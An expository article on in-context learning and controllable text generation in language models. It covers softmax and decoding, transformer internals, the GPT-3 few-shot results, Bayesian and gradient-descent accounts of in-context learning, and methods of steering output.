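# In-Context Learning and Controllable Text Generation in Language Models

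## How language models use a prompt and where their output can be controlled

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. The large models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the network predicts text well. The model continues whatever text a user supplies, called the prompt. If the prompt contains a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, the model will usually continue with the French for that word, without being retrained. Researchers call this in-context learning. People who build or use a model can also push its output toward a property they want, such as a polite tone, a fixed length or valid computer code, which is called controllable text generation. Both work by changing the probabilities that the model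 gives to whatever comes next.

### From text to probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries. It produces text one token at a time. The chain rule of probability makes this possible, because the probability of any text is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

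The identity holds exactly for any distribution over texts. The model supplies each factor, the next-token distribution. The prompt appears in every factor, so changing it can alter every token of the answer.

The network outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the text so far is "The soup is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "hot", "cold" and "green", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If we add 1 to the logit of "cold", "hot" and "cold" tie at 0.468 each and "green" drops to 0.063, even though its logit is unchanged. Adding 1 to all three logits would leave the probabilities the same, because they depend only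 on the differences between logits.

Decoding turns these distributions into text. The simplest method always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to its probability, as *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes in a survey of decoding methods. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. In the example, the probability of "hot" rises to 0.867 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.506 at temperature 2. The network then runs again on the text with the chosen token added. If sampling produces "cold", the network predicts every later token from text in which the soup is cold.

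### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as a stored vector for the token itself. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this vector as a communication channel: every layer reads from it and adds its own result back, and the channel does no processing of its own. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as

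$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the other terms are what the attention heads and the MLP of each layer have added. Since the contributions add up, a researcher can isolate one of them, remove it, or add a vector of their own. After the last layer, as *VISIT* (2023) sets out, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model that OpenAI described in 2020, the stream is 12,288 numbers wide and passes through 96 layers.

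Attention heads move information between positions. At every position, each head computes a query, a key and a value, which are smaller vectors derived from the stream. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the current and all earlier positions, runs the scores through a softmax to get weights, and adds the weighted mix of values to the current position's stream. Separate matrices determine where a head copies from and what it copies. Elhage and colleagues also showed that a transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the present one, so it can learn little beyond patterns such as "Obama" often following "Barack". An example at the start of a prompt can therefore affect an answer at the end only through attention heads, some of which, the induction heads, are central to explanations of in-context learning.

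The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) in each layer processes each position independently, while attention heads read the states at the current and preceding positions (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). The MLP multiplies the stream by a matrix that expands it (fourfold in GPT-3), applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that restores the original width. According to Barez and colleagues, MLPs often transform features of the text and retrieve facts. For instance, a head might bring "capital of" and "France" together at one position, and an MLP there could then supply "Paris". In real models, heads and MLPs don't divide the work this cleanly, so the example is not a general rule.

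### Pretraining and post-training

The weights get their values in two broad phases. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text, and an optimiser adjusts the weights at each step to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained it on 300 billion tokens, about 60 percent of them from a filtered crawl of the web and the rest from other web pages, books and Wikipedia. The objective rewards only prediction and leaves open how the network achieves it. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that training on this simple objective can produce quite sophisticated internal mechanisms.

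A pretrained model continues text, which is not always what a user wants. Given a question, it may produce a list of further questions, since web pages contain such lists. Post-training adjusts the weights again, on less data and with a different target, so that the model follows instructions and behaves acceptably. The usual methods are fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, often from people's preferences between answers. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) treats training, alignment and inference as separate stages. Inference is the stage at which the finished model answers prompts. In-context learning needs an explanation because inference ordinarily does not change the weights, as both training phases do.

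### In-context learning in the GPT-3 experiments

Before GPT-3, the standard way to make a language model do a new task was to fine-tune it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues put the task into the prompt instead and left the weights alone. They compared prompts of three kinds:

- A zero-shot prompt has an instruction in ordinary language and no examples.
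- A one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, a worked example with its answer.
- A few-shot prompt has as many demonstrations as fit, typically 10 to 100 in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens.

The query, the new input that the model must answer, comes last. For example, in the few-shot prompt "hello → bonjour, thank you → merci, goodbye →", the query is "goodbye" and the right continuation is "au revoir". For each test question, the researchers drew the demonstrations at random from the task's training set. On multiple-choice tasks they compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, and on open questions they had it generate an answer.

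The percentages of correct answers varied a good deal from one benchmark to the next:

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

On TriviaQA, the few-shot result beat the fine-tuned systems that Brown and colleagues listed, the best of which reached 68.0 percent using document retrieval. On Natural Questions, it scored 29.9 percent, well below the fine-tuned systems, which scored up to 44.5 percent. Across the paper's benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did, which suggests that larger models make better use of demonstrations.

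The LAMBADA row differs from the others. The task is to supply the final word of a passage, but nothing in the passage shows that the missing word is the last one, so a model also gives probability to words that would extend the sentence. Brown and colleagues rewrote the items as fill-in-the-blank questions. GPT-3 gained ten points with several demonstrations in that format, but did worse with one than with none. The smallest model in the study lost almost 20 points in the few-shot format. The ten-point gain can hardly reflect new knowledge of English. The demonstrations showed the model what kind of answer the task required, and it took several of them and a large model for this to work.

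"Learning" may therefore be the wrong word. Brown and colleagues meant their terms to be neutral on whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one it met in pretraining. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, goes further and calls the word misleading, because the prompt may only specify a skill that the training data already contained. Learning a new task and recognising a familiar one would both raise accuracy, so figures like those above cannot show which is happening.

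### A narrow and a broad sense

In-context learning, in the narrow sense that grew out of the GPT-3 paper, means performing a task inferred from the prompt without changing the model's weights. The prompt is typically a list of demonstrations followed by a query. Other researchers use the term for any adaptation to context. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures it without reference to tasks, by taking the model's loss (its prediction error) at the 500th token of a document and subtracting the loss at the 50th. Later tokens are easier to predict because more text precedes them, and the size of the drop in loss is the score.

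*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives a general definition of in-context learning. A set of sequences requires some kind of in-context learning if the best possible predictor does better when it sees the earlier items than when it sees only the current item and its position. This definition covers few-shot prompting, but also following an instruction, playing a role, continuing a numerical series and working out what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. The model must use the sentence to bind properties to objects, which resembles on a small scale what it does with demonstrations.

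The broad sense usefully links few-shot prompting to ordinary language processing, from which it may well have developed. Its drawback, which Olsson and colleagues concede, is that a falling loss does not isolate any particular behaviour. A model might predict late tokens better because it has picked up the document's topic and vocabulary, and still be poor at inferring a task from examples. Evidence about one sense therefore does not automatically apply to the other. Lampinen and colleagues note with some regret that most theoretical and mechanistic work has dealt with the few-shot case.

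### Controllable generation

In-context learning concerns what a model does with its prompt. Controllable generation starts from the other end, with a property that someone wants the output to have. Call the text *x* and the wanted attribute *a*; the attribute might be a positive sentiment, a topic or the absence of insults. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, define the goal as sampling from $p(x \mid a)$, the model's own distribution over texts conditional on the attribute. By Bayes' rule,

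$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\, p(a \mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the model's ordinary distribution, and $p(a \mid x)$ is the probability that a text has the attribute, which in practice comes from a classifier. The formula requires more than a high classifier score. Two texts that satisfy the attribute equally well keep the relative probabilities the model gave them, so the ideal controlled output stays as fluent and varied as the model's other writing about the same thing. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) states the same requirement in words and gives the example of an answer to a gardener, "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", which is on topic but ungrammatical.

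The rule can also be applied token by token, by multiplying each next-token probability by the chance that the finished text will have the attribute if that token comes next, then rescaling. In the soup example, if those chances are 0.1 for "hot", 0.8 for "cold" and 0.5 for "green", the products are 0.067, 0.196 and 0.045. After rescaling, "cold" leads with about 0.64, followed by "hot" with 0.22 and "green" with 0.15. The hard part is finding the chances, because each is an average over every way the text might continue. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token continuation can take about 10<sup>94</sup> forms, so practical methods approximate these averages.

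### Four places to act

Methods for controlling a language model's output act on the prompt, the activations (the vectors that the network computes as it runs), the next-token probabilities, or the weights. Liang and colleagues classify weight changes as training-stage methods and the other three as inference-stage methods. In practice, the methods differ mainly in the access to the model that each requires.

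Anyone who can send text to a model can adjust its output through the prompt, but only coarsely. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023) points out that natural language makes it hard to express how strongly an attribute should be present. For example, "somewhat formal" doesn't specify an exact degree of formality.

Changing activations requires access to the network's internals while it runs, which in effect limits the method to the company that operates the model and anyone with a downloadable copy. They can choose the direction and strength of the change, and the layer and token position where it acts (*One Token Can Be Enough*, 2026). The change may put the network into a state that no prompt could produce, so its success does not show that a user could get the same behaviour by typing (*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, 2026). Finding the mechanism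 responsible for a behaviour does not ensure control over it either, and Barez and colleagues list getting from explanation to reliable intervention as one of the field's open problems.

Changing next-token probabilities requires access to the logits at every step and the ability to alter them before decoding picks a token, but it doesn't require access to the weights. An operator can combine this with changes to activations. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) concludes that a frozen model's behaviour can change materially through mechanisms used only during inference. Two services could therefore run identical weights and give noticeably different answers.

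Changing a model's weights requires access to them or to a provider's training service, as well as data and computing power. The change then applies to every later prompt. Weng and colleagues object that retraining for each new attribute is expensive and can damage fluency.

The four overlap somewhat. Prefix-tuning, for example, places a sequence of optimised vectors in front of the user's text. Wang and colleagues classify it as prompt engineering, but the vectors do not correspond to words anyone could type, and finding them requires access to the network's internals.

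All four can steer a model, which means making a wanted kind of output more probable. Constraining a model means ensuring that every output in some stated range of situations meets a requirement. Conditioning on an attribute does not do this, because conditional models place no hard constraints on their output, as *Neural Language Generation* (2020) observes. In the soup example, steering toward "cold" lowered the probability of "hot" from 0.665 to 0.22, so a model sampling from that distribution would still produce "hot" about once in every five attempts.

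## In-context learning as Bayesian inference about the task

The GPT-3 experiments left open whether demonstrations teach a model a task or help it identify one from pretraining. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, developed the second possibility into a mathematical theory. The theory starts from the fact that documents are coherent. A Wikipedia biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Xie and colleagues call such a regularity a concept. The concept is latent because the document never names it, and a network predicts the rest of a document better if it infers the concept from the first few sentences.

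Few-shot prompting would then be a by-product. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 assigned the highest probability to "Polish" after "Marie Curie was". Many other continuations would be good English, but the demonstrations indicate a pattern of names and nationalities.

### The latent-concept formula

Write *x* for the whole prompt, *y* for the continuation and *c* for a concept. The rules of probability give

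$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid x, c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

The overall prediction is an average of the predictions under each concept $c$, weighted by the probability of that concept given the prompt $x$. By Bayes' rule, this weight, the posterior $p(c \mid x)$, is proportional to $p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$, where the prior $p(c)$ reflects how common the concept was in the pretraining text. Demonstrations change the posterior without changing the network's parameters.

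Suppose that pretraining text contains nine lists of countries with their capitals for every list of countries with their largest cities. A prompt contains demonstrations such as "Turkey → Istanbul". These pairs also appear in lists of capitals, because people often mistake the largest city for the capital, but suppose each is three times as probable in a list of largest cities. The query is "Australia", and "Sydney" has probability 0.75 in a list of largest cities and 0.25 in a list of capitals.

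| Demonstrations | Odds, capital to largest city | Posterior of "largest city" | Probability of "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 1 to 9 | 0.90 | 0.700 |

Every demonstration divides the odds by three. The probability of "Sydney" approaches 0.75 but never passes it, because even a list of largest cities contains mistakes. A stronger prior only delays the switch. If the odds started at 90 to 1, reaching the same point would take about two more demonstrations.

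### Why prompts work although they look odd

A prompt made of several demonstrations has a very low probability under the pretraining distribution, because ordinary text rarely joins examples this way. A prompt that lists people's nationalities might put "Mahatma Gandhi" right after "German", but in a biography "German" is usually followed by an occupation and hardly ever by another person's name. Standard theorems about Bayesian updating usually assume that the data come from the distribution the learner expects, so Xie and colleagues needed a new proof.

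Prompts can still work because Bayes' rule compares concepts with one another. If the jump from "Istanbul" to the next country has a probability of one in a thousand under both concepts, that factor cancels and the figures in the table don't change. The jump affects the odds only if its probability differs between the concepts. If it were three times as probable in a list of capitals, it would exactly cancel the evidence from each demonstration, and the odds would stay at 9 to 1 however long the prompt was.

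The theorem generalises this. Xie and colleagues represent each concept as a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random through unseen states and emits a token at each one. The concept fixes the probabilities of moving from state to state. Let the demonstrations come from concept $c^*$ and have *k* tokens each. The theorem requires, for every rival concept *c*,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(c^* \,\|\, c) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

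Here $\mathrm{KL}_j$, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the average evidence that the *j*-th token provides for $c^*$ over the rival. The terms on the right bound the error introduced by the unnatural start of each demonstration and the separator between demonstrations. If the condition holds, the rivals' share of the posterior vanishes as the number of demonstrations grows, and the model's top answer converges to the best possible one. Longer demonstrations add terms only on the left, so the wording of the inputs, as well as the labels, helps identify the task. A rival that fails the condition must predict nearly the same text as $c^*$, and in that case Xie and colleagues show, under extra assumptions, that the excess error falls roughly as 1/*k*.

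The proof also assumes that the network has fitted the pretraining distribution exactly and that $c^*$ was among the pretraining concepts. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

### The GINC experiments

Real networks fit their training data only approximately, so Xie and colleagues built a synthetic data set, GINC, to test whether the effect still occurs. They used five equally likely hidden Markov models to generate 1,000 documents, with about 10 million tokens in total. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, on these documents and tested them on prompts with 0 to 64 demonstrations of 3 to 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the demonstrations, as the theory predicts.

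They also varied the training data. A transformer trained on documents from a single concept showed no in-context learning, and neither did one trained on random transitions, although it had seen every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. Networks trained on the full mixture also failed to learn in context when the prompts came from five new concepts. In this setting, the networks could use demonstrations to identify a concept from training but not to learn a new one. Judging whether large language models have the same limit requires other evidence, chiefly from experiments with random labels and with more diverse training tasks.

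GINC also reproduced two awkward features of GPT-3. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percent. In a version with more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few demonstrations than with none, much as GPT-3 did worse on LAMBADA with one demonstration than with none. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar layout lowers accuracy at first, until the demonstrations provide enough evidence to outweigh it.

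### Predicting the learning curve

If in-context learning is Bayesian, the theory should predict how fast performance improves with each demonstration. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the expected probability of a correct next example after *n* demonstrations:

$$p_n = w_n P_1 + (1 - w_n) P_2, \qquad w_n = \frac{\rho_1 P_1^{Kn}}{\rho_1 P_1^{Kn} + \rho_2 P_2^{Kn}}$$

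The demonstrated task and its rivals have priors $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ and assign probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$ to a demonstration, respectively. The posterior of the demonstrated task is $w_n$. The coefficient *K* lets a demonstration count for more or less than one full update. With $\rho_1 = 0.1$, $\rho_2 = 0.9$, $P_1 = 0.75$, $P_2 = 0.25$, and *K* = 1, the formula gives the last column of the table above.

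Arora and colleagues trained networks on GINC and fitted the formula to the first 5 percent of each learning curve. It predicted the rest with an error of 4.9 percent of the mean probability, compared with 6.2 percent for a power law and higher errors for two other curves. The priors it recovered were roughly equal, as they are in GINC. However, the formula had no clear advantage on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Its average error was 16.3 percent, while the three other curves, which are not based on a theory of learning, had errors between 16.0 and 16.8 percent. Arora and colleagues therefore say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it.

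The formula is still useful because its parameters can be interpreted. Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that tuning had lowered the prior of unwanted behaviours but not the model's ability to learn them from demonstrations. In terms of the worked example, tuning had lowered the starting odds of these behaviours, but enough demonstrations would still overcome those odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the approach to vectors added to a model's activations.

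Not every task comes from a short list of candidates. Liu, Tang and Huang (2026), in *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling*, describe a task by *K* continuous parameters (a different *K* from the coefficient above). In their model, the network estimates the parameters from the demonstrations and answers the query with the estimate. The expected error, measured as a divergence from the true distribution of answers, eventually falls as *r*/*n*. For a broad family of distributions,

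$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left\{ J(x_Q)\, \bar{J}^{-1} \right\}$$

where the matrix $J(x_Q)$ records how sensitive the answer to the query is to each parameter, and $\bar J$ is the average of the same matrix over the demonstrations. A query whose answer depends heavily on a parameter is harder, unless the demonstrations are informative about that parameter. If the two matrices match, *r* is *K*/2, so a task with ten parameters and 50 demonstrations has an expected error of about 0.1.

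This result differs from the table, where the wrong concept's share of the posterior shrinks exponentially once the right one is ahead, because picking from a list is faster than estimating a continuous quantity. Liu and colleagues also use a maximum-likelihood estimate, which ignores priors, so their model has no equivalent of the table's 9 to 1 prior odds. Ignoring priors matters little with many demonstrations, because the data outweigh any reasonable prior, but few-shot prompts often contain only a handful. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test its formula on a language model.

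### The martingale test

A learning curve with the right shape does not establish that a model updates as Bayes' rule requires. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a stricter condition. They considered exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, a learner treats data as exchangeable only if its predictions have the form of Bayesian updating on some hidden parameter. Such a learner must satisfy the martingale property:

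$$p(Z_{n+1}=z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k}=z \mid z_{1:n}) \quad \text{for every } k \ge 1$$

After *n* observations, the forecast for the next one must equal the forecast for any later one. Suppose a learner starts with every bias of a coin equally likely and sees 7 heads in 10 flips. Its probability of heads on flip 11 is 8/12, or 2/3. Heads on flip 11 would raise its estimate for flip 12 to 9/13, and tails would lower it to 8/13. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the 2/3 and 1/3 probabilities of heads and tails, is again 2/3.

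A Bayesian learner gains no information from data it generates itself. If a language model's average forecast drifts as it generates data, the model has changed its estimate without evidence. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a model to generate the other 50 results. Without exchangeability, the trial's conclusion could depend on which missing patient's result the model generates first.

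Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models data from known distributions, had each model generate many continuations, and tested whether these resembled continuations from a true Bayesian learner. After 50 coin flips, continuations of 25 flips mostly passed, with GPT-4 the main exception, but continuations of 100 flips failed more often. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. A Bayesian learner's uncertainty about the coin also shrinks at a known rate as flips accumulate, but the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly. The researchers concluded that these results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

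The long coin sequences are the weakest part of this evidence. If a model has a 1 percent chance of going off track at each flip, it will go off track in 22 percent of 25-flip continuations and 63 percent of 100-flip ones. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The failures on shorter continuations, such as those with numbers drawn from a bell curve, are harder to dismiss.

### Approximate inference as a reply

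The martingale test also presupposes that a Bayesian learner would treat order as irrelevant. Order usually matters in text, and a learner that allowed for drift in a coin's bias would fail the test without breaking Bayes' rule. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) contains signs that language models behave this way. The researchers showed models 50 flips of a coin that favoured heads, followed by 50 of one that favoured tails. Ordinary Bayesian updating matched the general course of the predictions, but a version that discounts older flips fitted better, in some cases almost perfectly. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a flip ten places back counts about a third as much as a new one.

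Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors, since every model they tested expected too many heads before seeing any flips. *BayesBench* (2026), which also follows models over 100 flips, found that predictions usually move in the right direction, but that smaller models often stay too close to one half and larger ones frequently become overconfident. Poor priors cannot be the whole explanation, because their effect should shrink as flips accumulate.

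Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are not exactly Bayesian and measure how much this worsens their predictions. After 256 binary symbols, encoding with the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B took 0.020 more bits per symbol than encoding with those of a Bayesian reference, and the 14-billion-weight version took 0.011 more. For comparison, a fair coin flip takes one bit to encode. Simple frequency counting does almost as well at that length, so shorter sequences are a better test. After four symbols from a four-letter alphabet, the 7-billion-weight model's predictions, averaged over orderings, were much closer to the Bayesian reference than to the observed frequencies. The models tested are therefore not exactly Bayesian, but something close to Bayesian updating remains a good description of how they predict simple sequences.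 A comparable measurement isn't possible for ordinary language tasks because nobody knows the correct posterior.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested explicit probability judgments. They told models the prior probabilities of eight invented protein classes, how six experiments worked and a series of results, then asked for updated probabilities. Models that had to answer immediately were badly wrong after a few experiments. Models that first wrote out their reasoning came close to the exact answer, and where no exact formula existed, Gemini 2.5 Pro approximated the answer well by running code. This does little to support Xie and colleagues, who were explaining a single next-token prediction, because a model can write out Bayes' rule and do the arithmetic whether or not each next-token prediction is itself Bayesian inference.

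### What the account leaves open about the computation

The latent-concept formula relates a prompt to a distribution over answers but does not specify the steps between them. Chlon and colleagues could read the running count of symbols from Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream almost perfectly. When they transplanted a small part of the activations from one prompt into another, the output moved most of the way toward what the first prompt would have produced. The network therefore keeps and uses the count that a Bayesian learner would need, but a program that merely counts frequencies would need it too.

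They also traced one departure from exact Bayesian updating, dependence on the order of the data, to position encoding. Small transformers trained without position information gave the same prediction for every ordering, while those trained with any of the four standard position encodings gave predictions that varied with the order.

The account also doesn't explain differences between networks, because it concerns only the pretraining distribution. In one GINC setting, an LSTM reached 96 percent in-context accuracy and a 12-layer transformer reached 81 percent, although the LSTM was slightly worse at predicting ordinary GINC text.

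Even a perfect match with Bayesian predictions would not show how a network computes them. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that small transformers trained on synthetic regression problems closely reproduce the predictions of the ideal Bayesian mixture. But in linear regression with bell-curve noise and a bell-curve prior, the Bayesian average over all possible lines gives the same answer as ridge regression, a standard method that fits a single line by minimising an error.

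## In-context learning as an implicit weight update

Several research groups have proposed that in-context learning works through something equivalent to training on the demonstrations. This would happen within a forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output, without changing the stored weights. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers trained on data other than text, and the case is much stronger for them than for language models.

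### Transformers trained on linear functions

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights only on linear functions. Each prompt contained example inputs *x*, each made of 20 random numbers, with their outputs $y = w \cdot x$, and the network had to predict the output for a new input. The 20 coefficients in *w* were fixed within a prompt but changed between prompts.

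Twenty pairs are enough to determine *w*, so least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear function to data, then makes no error. The transformer's squared error, divided by 20, was 0.02 after 20 pairs and 0.0006 after 40. Always answering zero would give an error of about 1. Training included 32 million different versions of *w*, but even the best of them would give an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt. Memorization therefore cannot explain the result, and the network must have learned a procedure for fitting linear functions.

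### One step of gradient descent in an attention head

Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, is one candidate for that procedure. It calculates how the error on the data changes with each weight, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

The demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow the rule $y = 2x$, and a model with one weight *w* predicts *wx*. If the error is $\tfrac12\sum_i (wx_i - y_i)^2$, its slope with respect to *w* is $\sum_i (wx_i - y_i)x_i$. At *w* = 0 the slope is −2 × 1 − 4 × 2 = −10. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves *w* from 0 to 1, so the model's answer for the query 3 rises from 0 to 3, halfway to the right answer of 6. A second step would take *w* to 1.5 and a third to 1.75.

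An attention head can reach the same answer without ever storing *w*. Let the key of each demonstration be its *x*, let the value be its *y*, and let the head's query vector be 3. The head multiplies each key by the query vector and uses the products directly as weights on the values. With an output scale of 0.1, it computes 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. The two calculations agree because they group the same sum differently:

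$$\Big(\eta \sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\, x_q \;=\; \eta \sum_i y_i\, (x_i x_q)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $x_q$ the query. On the left, gradient descent combines the demonstrations into a weight and applies it to the query. On the right, attention compares the query with each demonstration and adds up the labels.

This head uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. With the softmax, the products 3 and 6 would become weights of 0.047 and 0.953, and the answer would be 0.39. The match is therefore exact for a simplified transformer but not for the standard one.

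Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave this construction for inputs and outputs of any dimension and tested whether a trained layer would match it. They trained one layer of linear attention on problems with ten-dimensional inputs and ten demonstrations. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size. Since different algorithms can produce similar predictions, they also compared the weights. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two gave a network that worked equally well. The layer and the gradient step also failed in similar ways when inputs were larger than those in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that, on linear regression data, the best possible layer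 of this kind performs one step of gradient descent.

In ordinary prompts, an input and its label are separate tokens, but the construction needs both in one token. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a two-layer network on separate tokens. Its first layer appeared to copy each pair into one token, and its second layer performed a single gradient step. They could train this network only with a softmax in the first layer.

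### Deeper networks use other algorithms

Plain gradient descent no longer describes the network's behavior well once it has several layers. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained networks with two or five layers of linear attention performed better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. The networks behaved like a faster variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step.

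Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that transformers can implement gradient descent and ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights to the squared error. They then trained standard transformers, including softmax, on linear problems. One-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, though the match was still poor. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more came closest to least squares.

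In the worked example, one gradient step gives a prediction of 3, ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives 5, and least squares gives 6. But ridge regression with a penalty of 5 also gives 3, so a single prediction cannot identify the algorithm. Akyürek and colleagues compared predictions over many data sets. They also trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to read quantities out of the original networks' activations. The probes could recover the sum of the products $x_i y_i$ from about layer 7 and the fitted coefficients from about layer 12. Ridge regression would need these quantities in the same order. However, the network encoded them in a more complicated form than the mathematical constructions do.

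When the researchers added noise to the labels, large networks matched ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty, which is the noise variance divided by the prior variance of the coefficients. Bayesian inference and a regression algorithm are therefore compatible explanations in this setting.

### Context as a rank-1 change to the MLP

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, a paper they revised in 2026, dropped the assumptions of linear attention and regression data. They proved that, for a given query, the context has exactly the same effect on a transformer block as a particular change to the weights of its MLP. In the simplest case, where the MLP receives only the output of the attention layer, the change is

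$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\|A(x)\|^2}, \qquad \delta = A(C,x) - A(x)$$

*C* is the context, such as a list of demonstrations, and *x* is the query token. $A(C,x)$ and $A(x)$ are the attention layer's outputs at *x* with and without the context, and their difference, $\delta$, is the effect of the context. *W* is the first weight matrix of the MLP. The symbol $\top$ turns a column into a row, and $\|A(x)\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A(x)$ and must not be zero.

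The proof takes three lines. Remove the context, replace *W* by $W + \Delta W$, and multiply out:

$$\begin{aligned}
(W+\Delta W)\,A(x) &= WA(x) + W\delta\,\frac{A(x)^{\top}A(x)}{\|A(x)\|^2}\\
&= WA(x) + W\delta\\
&= WA(C,x)
\end{aligned}$$

The fraction equals 1, and the last line follows from the definition of $\delta$. The rest of the MLP receives the same input as it would with the context, so it gives the same output. $\Delta W$ has rank 1 because it is one column multiplied by one row. Other matrices would also work, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

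For example, let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A(x)=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad A(C,x)=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\quad\text{so}\quad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Both $(W+\Delta W)A(x)$ and $WA(C,x)$ equal (3, 2). This $\Delta W$ would have no effect on a second query whose attention output without context is (0, 1), so the same context would generally require a different matrix for that query.

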